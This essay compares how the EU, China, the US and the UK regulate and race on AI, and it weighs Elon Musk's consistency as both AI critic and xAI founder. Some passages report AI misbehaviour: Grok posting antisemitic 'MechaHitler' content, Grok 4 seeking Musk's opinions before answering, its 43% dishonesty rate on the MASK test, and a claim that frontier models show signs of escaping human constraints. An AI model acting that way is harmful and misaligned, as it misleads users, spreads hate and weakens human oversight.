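The EU has gone furthest in restricting AI by law. None of the other three powers had a comparable law for frontier AI when the EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. The act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The company behind such a model must test it, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. From August 2026 the European Commission could fine companies that broke these rules up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and could require them to withdraw a model from the European market.

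In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months to another part of the act, which covers "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring or credit decisions. Companies had complained that they would not be ready. The proposal was a retreat on consumer and worker protection, but it did not change the duties that deal with the dangers discussed at Bletchley. Critics nonetheless treated it as a retreat from AI safety in general.

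Europe has been just as open about wanting more AI of its own. In Paris von der Leyen set aside €20 billion of the planned investment for four "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training advanced models. By November 2026 the plan had grown to seven, costing about €30 billion, Xinhua reported from a meeting of EU leaders in Dublin. That is more than 80 times what Britain announced for its public AI computers on the first day at Bletchley. Von der Leyen also said that Europe would need at least €500 billion for its broader goal of technological sovereignty. Money on this scale might let Europe catch up somewhat, but "first" doesn't describe its ambition well, because its leaders mostly talk about dependence on others.

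### China's two messages

Trump misdescribed Chinese law when he told CBS that China had no restrictions like the ones he feared. Since August 2023 China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to follow rules on content and training data, and many must pass a security assessment first. These rules owe much to the government's wish to control information, and following them would not necessarily make a model safe in the sense discussed at Bletchley.

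More recent statements come closer to that concern. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The same month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay arguing that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Party officials are among the journal's main readers. The government would have less reason to alarm them if it were only pretending to worry for the benefit of foreigners at summits, although foreigners read Qiushi too.

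China's ambition is at least as well documented. In 2017 its government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. A plan from August 2025 calls for AI agents and smart devices to spread through most of the economy within a few years. Prokerala reported that Xi Jinping, at the APEC summit, called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged other economies to adopt the technology in their industries. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy under licence, because China was trying to develop its own. He thought China was "probably many years behind" in that effort. Reuters reported his comments, which AsiaOne carried in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

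### Limits that governments proposed or refused

The US, the UK and the EU signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in September 2024, but China has not signed it. The convention is the only binding treaty from this period. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it largely exempts national security and sets no limit on how capable an AI system may become.

American and Chinese leaders have found it easier to agree about weapons than about AI development. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi widened the principle, agreeing, according to Bessent, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Bessent said that this had "nothing to do with competition". He was right, and the agreement is less useful as a test because both countries could obey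 it while each tried to build the most capable AI in the world. The title of BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) suggests a broader agreement, but AsiaOne's fuller account describes no limit on building models.

The dialogue that the US and China set up in September 2026 is closer to the subject of the Bletchley summit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" (Trump's preferred name for AI) where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". The governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected them also to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and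 China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They made no commitment to slow down, as ChinaTechNews noted in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Comparing test methods could still matter later, because the two countries would struggle to agree on when to stop if they measured danger differently.

Refusals to cooperate on governing AI are easier to find than offers. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the US "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. On the morning of Xi's visit to Washington a year later, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that this was "China's position also", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But Xi said that day that the two countries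 had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI development "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The following week Trump said that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. He said that the US was ahead of every other country and that he wanted to "keep it that way", according to KSL.

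This is the closest example in the record of a power rejecting a mutual limit, but it still falls short. Xi had not proposed a threshold, a pause or inspections, so Trump had nothing definite to accept or refuse. Trump's reason is also the one a confident front-runner would give, whatever they thought of the danger. Xi's remark is even easier to read either charitably or cynically, because a country that is behind would gain from almost any rule that held back the country in front.

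Some company leaders had gone further that month. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown and that Sam Altman of OpenAI also scaled back development. Musk backed the call to slow down. But Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, a problem he could not solve without the two governments.

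### Reading motives from the record

Restraint has mostly been strongest where governments had the least to lose from it. The EU passed the toughest law, but it has few companies for the frontier rules to hold back, so much of the burden falls on American ones. China's leader talks about human control while his country is trying to catch up. The US has the most to lose from a limit and has been the most hostile to one. A cynic would expect this pattern, since a country that is behind has every reason to call for a slowdown. But four sincere governments might produce it too, because even people who fear a catastrophe will accept a limit more readily when they lose little by it.

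A country's position in the AI race does not fully explain its policy. The US was ahead under both Biden and Trump, yet Biden required companies to report their safety tests and Trump abolished the requirement within hours of taking office. The beliefs of the people in charge, or the wishes of their supporters, must have made some difference. The change also makes the cartoon a poor likeness of the later United States. Trump has called fears of AI's threat to humanity a "hoax" (as KSL reports) while repeatedly announcing that he means to win. He may be badly wrong about the risk, but he states openly the ambition that the cartoon puts in a thought bubble.

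The UK, the EU, China and the US under Biden all publicly warned about AI and publicly stated their ambitions for it. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that the US and China both have an interest in avoiding catastrophe but have "both professed the value of AI for global competition". Spending plans and statutes can show how a government ranked those two aims when they conflicted, but not how likely its ministers privately thought a catastrophe was. Observers could learn more from how a government responded to a specific offer of mutual limits with inspections, but by December 2026 none of the four had publicly made such an offer to any of the others.

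## Musk's own AI company and the accusation turned back on him

When Musk posted the cartoon, his company xAI was days away from releasing its first model. The cartoon shows four figures warning about AI while thinking about building it first. The same accusation could be made against Musk, who had been warning about AI in public for nine years.

### From warnings to a company

In 2014 Musk said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that developing AI was like "summoning the demon", and that stories about people who think they can control the demon never end well. The next year he gave $10 million for AI safety research and helped found OpenAI, then a non-profit. Pastis (2023), in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*, also recalls his 2017 speech to American state governors, in which he called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human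 civilization" and asked for regulation. That September he wrote on Twitter that competition between countries for the best AI was the "most likely cause of WW3". So he had been suspicious of governments for at least six years when he posted the cartoon.

In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with AI risk, asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Musk and more than 1,000 other people signed it. *Elon Musk says AI will create a future* (Taylor, 2023) quotes the letter's argument that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Musk had registered an AI company called X.AI in Nevada thirteen days before the letter came out. He announced it as xAI on 12 July, and it released its first model, Grok, to a group of testers on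 the weekend after the summit.

GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023) fairly concluded that Musk had "long played it both ways", warning about AI while investing in it. But it made him sound gloomier at Lancaster House than he was, quoting him as calling AI potentially "the most destructive force in history", where both Henshall and Taylor heard "disruptive". GZERO Media did not mention the cartoon. Henshall did, and noted in the same sentence that Musk had himself endorsed slowing AI down, but drew no conclusion from it. Katja Grace's 2026 essay on coordination comes closest to applying the cartoon's accusation to companies, since Musk is one of the four leaders she challenges for warning about AI while racing to build it.

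### Did he exempt himself from the pause?

The letter is probably the best evidence for the charge of hypocrisy against Musk. He signed it, asking others for restraint, before the public knew about X.AI. A pause would also have helped a newcomer, who could have hired staff and bought chips while the leading companies waited.

But the letter exempted nobody, and xAI's first model was not more powerful than GPT-4, the limit the letter set. By xAI's own figures, the first Grok scored 73% on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, against 86% for GPT-4. The six months the letter asked for had also passed by the time xAI released Grok. The limit was convenient for Musk because his own company was nowhere near it, but it would have applied to him too if he had caught up.

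### The theory of the curious machine

Shortly after announcing xAI, Musk explained his approach to safety in a streamed discussion with Representatives Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher. Henshall quotes him saying that "a maximally curious AI", one trying to understand the universe, "is going to be pro-humanity". He reasoned that a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them, so a curious AI would want to keep them.

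An AI could find people interesting without wishing them well, just as biologists find mice interesting but keep them in cages. A curious AI might learn more from a few thousand people under controlled conditions than from billions living as they please, or it might find a more interesting use for the land and energy that people need. The theory also assumes that xAI can reliably give a model a chosen goal. If xAI could do that, it could make its AI care about people directly instead of relying on curiosity.

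Musk has a better argument when he talks about truth. People can supervise an AI more easily if it reports honestly what it knows and what it is doing. Grok is a poor example of this, though. In July 2025 it posted attacks on Jews on X and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI had to delete many of the posts. Days later, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's own opinions before answering a contentious question. xAI explained that the model, when asked what it thought, had looked for what the company or Musk might have said. xAI then changed the model's instructions. Grok may simply be a bad attempt at a truth-seeking AI, so its failures don't refute Musk's theory, but he can't yet point to an AI of the kind he says would be safe.

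### Would others build it anyway?

Musk also said in July 2023 that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that this wasn't realistic, so xAI would try to build it well. He apparently made a starker version of this argument three years later to the staff of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) cites five anonymous insiders who said Musk told the staff that AI models were sure to become too advanced for people to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build the technology before other companies did. If their account is accurate, Musk said aloud both what each government in the cartoon says and what it only thinks.

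Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, asks why it matters who builds AI first if nobody will be able to control it. One answer is that the first builder might still shape the AI's goals before losing control of it. This makes Musk's position coherent, but it relies heavily on his theory of curiosity, under which an AI that nobody controls might be harmless if its goals favor keeping people around.

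Musk was right that others would build advanced AI without him. OpenAI and Google were both well ahead of xAI when it started. But one more competitor could still do harm. In the racing model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams take less care as the number of teams grows. If the teams are fully hostile to one another, going from four to five raises the chance of disaster from 75% to 80%.

A careful newcomer would not help much in that model. If a fifth team joined the four and insisted on complete safety, while the others stayed at their chosen level of one quarter, it would win about once in 5,000 races because caution would slow it down too much. Real safety work does not always slow a team down that much, and some of it improves the product. Still, Musk's defence requires xAI to be more careful than its rivals and fast enough to beat them, and these aims conflict.

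### The referee

There is some evidence that Musk meant it when he told Sunak he supported a referee for AI. In August 2024 he backed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic dangers and be able to shut them down. The bill would have restricted his own company, xAI, so backing it went further than a general remark in favour of regulation. Musk said it was a tough call that would upset some people. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it in September.

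In July 2025 Musk's company xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI but declined the chapters on transparency and copyright, saying that other parts of the code would harm innovation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the whole code, while Meta refused all of it. xAI's choice was consistent with Musk's warnings, since the safety chapter dealt with the dangers he had described.

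The agreement Musk signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is harder to call refereeing, because in sport the players don't choose the referee and have to accept the referee's decisions. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised to set up internal controls, work with an independent auditor and have a committee of their own directors review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center replied that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, so Musk was no laxer than the other signatories.

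### Speed and safety at xAI

On 9 July 2025, the day after the "MechaHitler" posts, xAI launched Grok 4 as "the world's most powerful AI model", and Musk called it the smartest AI in the world. In *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, Hetzner (2025) judged that Musk had put speed before safety in the hope of overtaking Sam Altman of OpenAI. At the launch, Musk said the pace of progress was "in some ways a little terrifying". He expected AI to be good for humanity but had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would not be, since he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

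Boaz Barak, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, a competitor of xAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". xAI had released Grok 4 without a system card, the report on a model's safety tests that leading laboratories usually publish, and this was one of his objections. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI published results in August, about six weeks after the launch.

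That month xAI also published the final version of its safety framework. At the Seoul summit in 2024, it had joined other companies in promising to set limits on severe risks. It produced a draft in February 2025, then missed its own three-month deadline for finishing it. The framework contains numbers that outsiders can check. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as those for help with biological weapons, and must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures models to contradict what they believe.

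Grok 4 passed with a dishonesty rate of 43%, under the limit of 50%. The test is meant to be hard, so this doesn't mean that Grok lies in 43% of ordinary conversations. But Musk's argument for building AI depends on the AI seeking the truth, and a 50% limit is lenient for a company that makes that argument.

### "Dario is right"

By the summer of 2026 Musk no longer claimed that his AI company was in front. In February SpaceX had bought xAI, which later took the name SpaceXAI, for $250 billion in stock, according to The Information. In March Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it. In July he conceded that Anthropic was "obviously currently the leader in AI" (Washington Examiner, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*, 2026). In August SpaceXAI claimed to have matched leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Hall, *SpaceXAI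 releases Grok 4.6*, 2026), but Musk reportedly told Cursor's staff a few days later that it had fallen behind.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies had to slow the pace at which they made their models more capable (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). He wanted independent evaluators inside the laboratories and, eventually, an agreement that included China. An hour later Musk quoted the essay on X and added, "Dario is right." Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, treated this as a surprise because Musk had "pointedly not joined" earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but that overlooks the 2023 letter. The timing is more surprising, because only about four weeks earlier Musk had reportedly told Cursor's staff that SpaceX must get there first.

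Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, complains that Musk gave up nothing by posting the three words. Altman promised to admit independent evaluators as well, while Musk's post promised no action. Two days later Trump dismissed the idea as a "sick conspiracy", and by 17 September, when Grech wrote, neither Musk nor Altman had defended it. Grech calls this cowardice. Five days is a short time on which to base that charge, but events in the following weeks did little to clear Musk of it.

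SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.7 on 21 September, nine days after Musk's endorsement. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the model included safety improvements. The launch alone proves little, because Amodei had asked for slower progress, not a halt, and SpaceXAI had probably finished most of the training before Amodei published. The other companies' actions are more revealing. OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model on 28 September because of safety concerns, and Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks.

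VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, mention no similar step by Musk. They list leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft among those who had just renewed the call for limits, but not Musk, though he may still agree with them. They also found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, so nobody had yet made Musk choose between his endorsement and his company.

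Self-interest can't fully explain Musk's support for slowing AI development. Amodei and Altman were ahead of him and wanted to slow down too, and he had been warning about AI long before he had an AI company to protect. But his timing gives cynics a reason for suspicion, because he asked for a pause in 2023, when he had no model, and backed a slowdown in 2026, when he was losing. Governments that had fallen behind also tended to favour restraint.

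### What his inconsistency affects

Musk's conduct, including running his own AI company, cannot make the cartoon false. Whether Britain, America, Europe and China wanted to build AI first depends on what they did and planned, including their supercomputers and strategies.

Musk's own AI company limits what he can accuse others of in the cartoon. If building AI while warning about it proves a warning insincere, then Musk's own warnings are insincere too. If he can honestly fear AI and still race because he expects others to race without him, then so can a government. He can consistently accuse the four powers of wanting to be first, since he wants that too, but he can't treat that as proof that their fear is a pretence and still expect people to believe his own.

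His record also affects how far to trust him when nobody can check what he says. The warning doesn't depend much on his word, since Yoshua Bengio and other scientists who run no competing company also make it. His word matters much more for his assurances about Grok, or for a promise to slow down if his rivals did. After the missed deadline and the late safety results, a sensible rival would want inspectors to verify that he was keeping such a promise.

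Musk's company also shows that companies are in the race alongside governments, and that the two are hard to separate. In June 2026 the US Justice Department asked a court to dismiss a pollution lawsuit over gas turbines at one of xAI's data centres near Memphis. According to Techdirt, the department argued that cutting off the power would threaten national security because the AI developed there supports military operations. A government can therefore pursue the ambition shown in its thought bubble in the cartoon by protecting a private company. Any treaty to slow the race would have to bind companies like Musk's as well as the governments that signed it.
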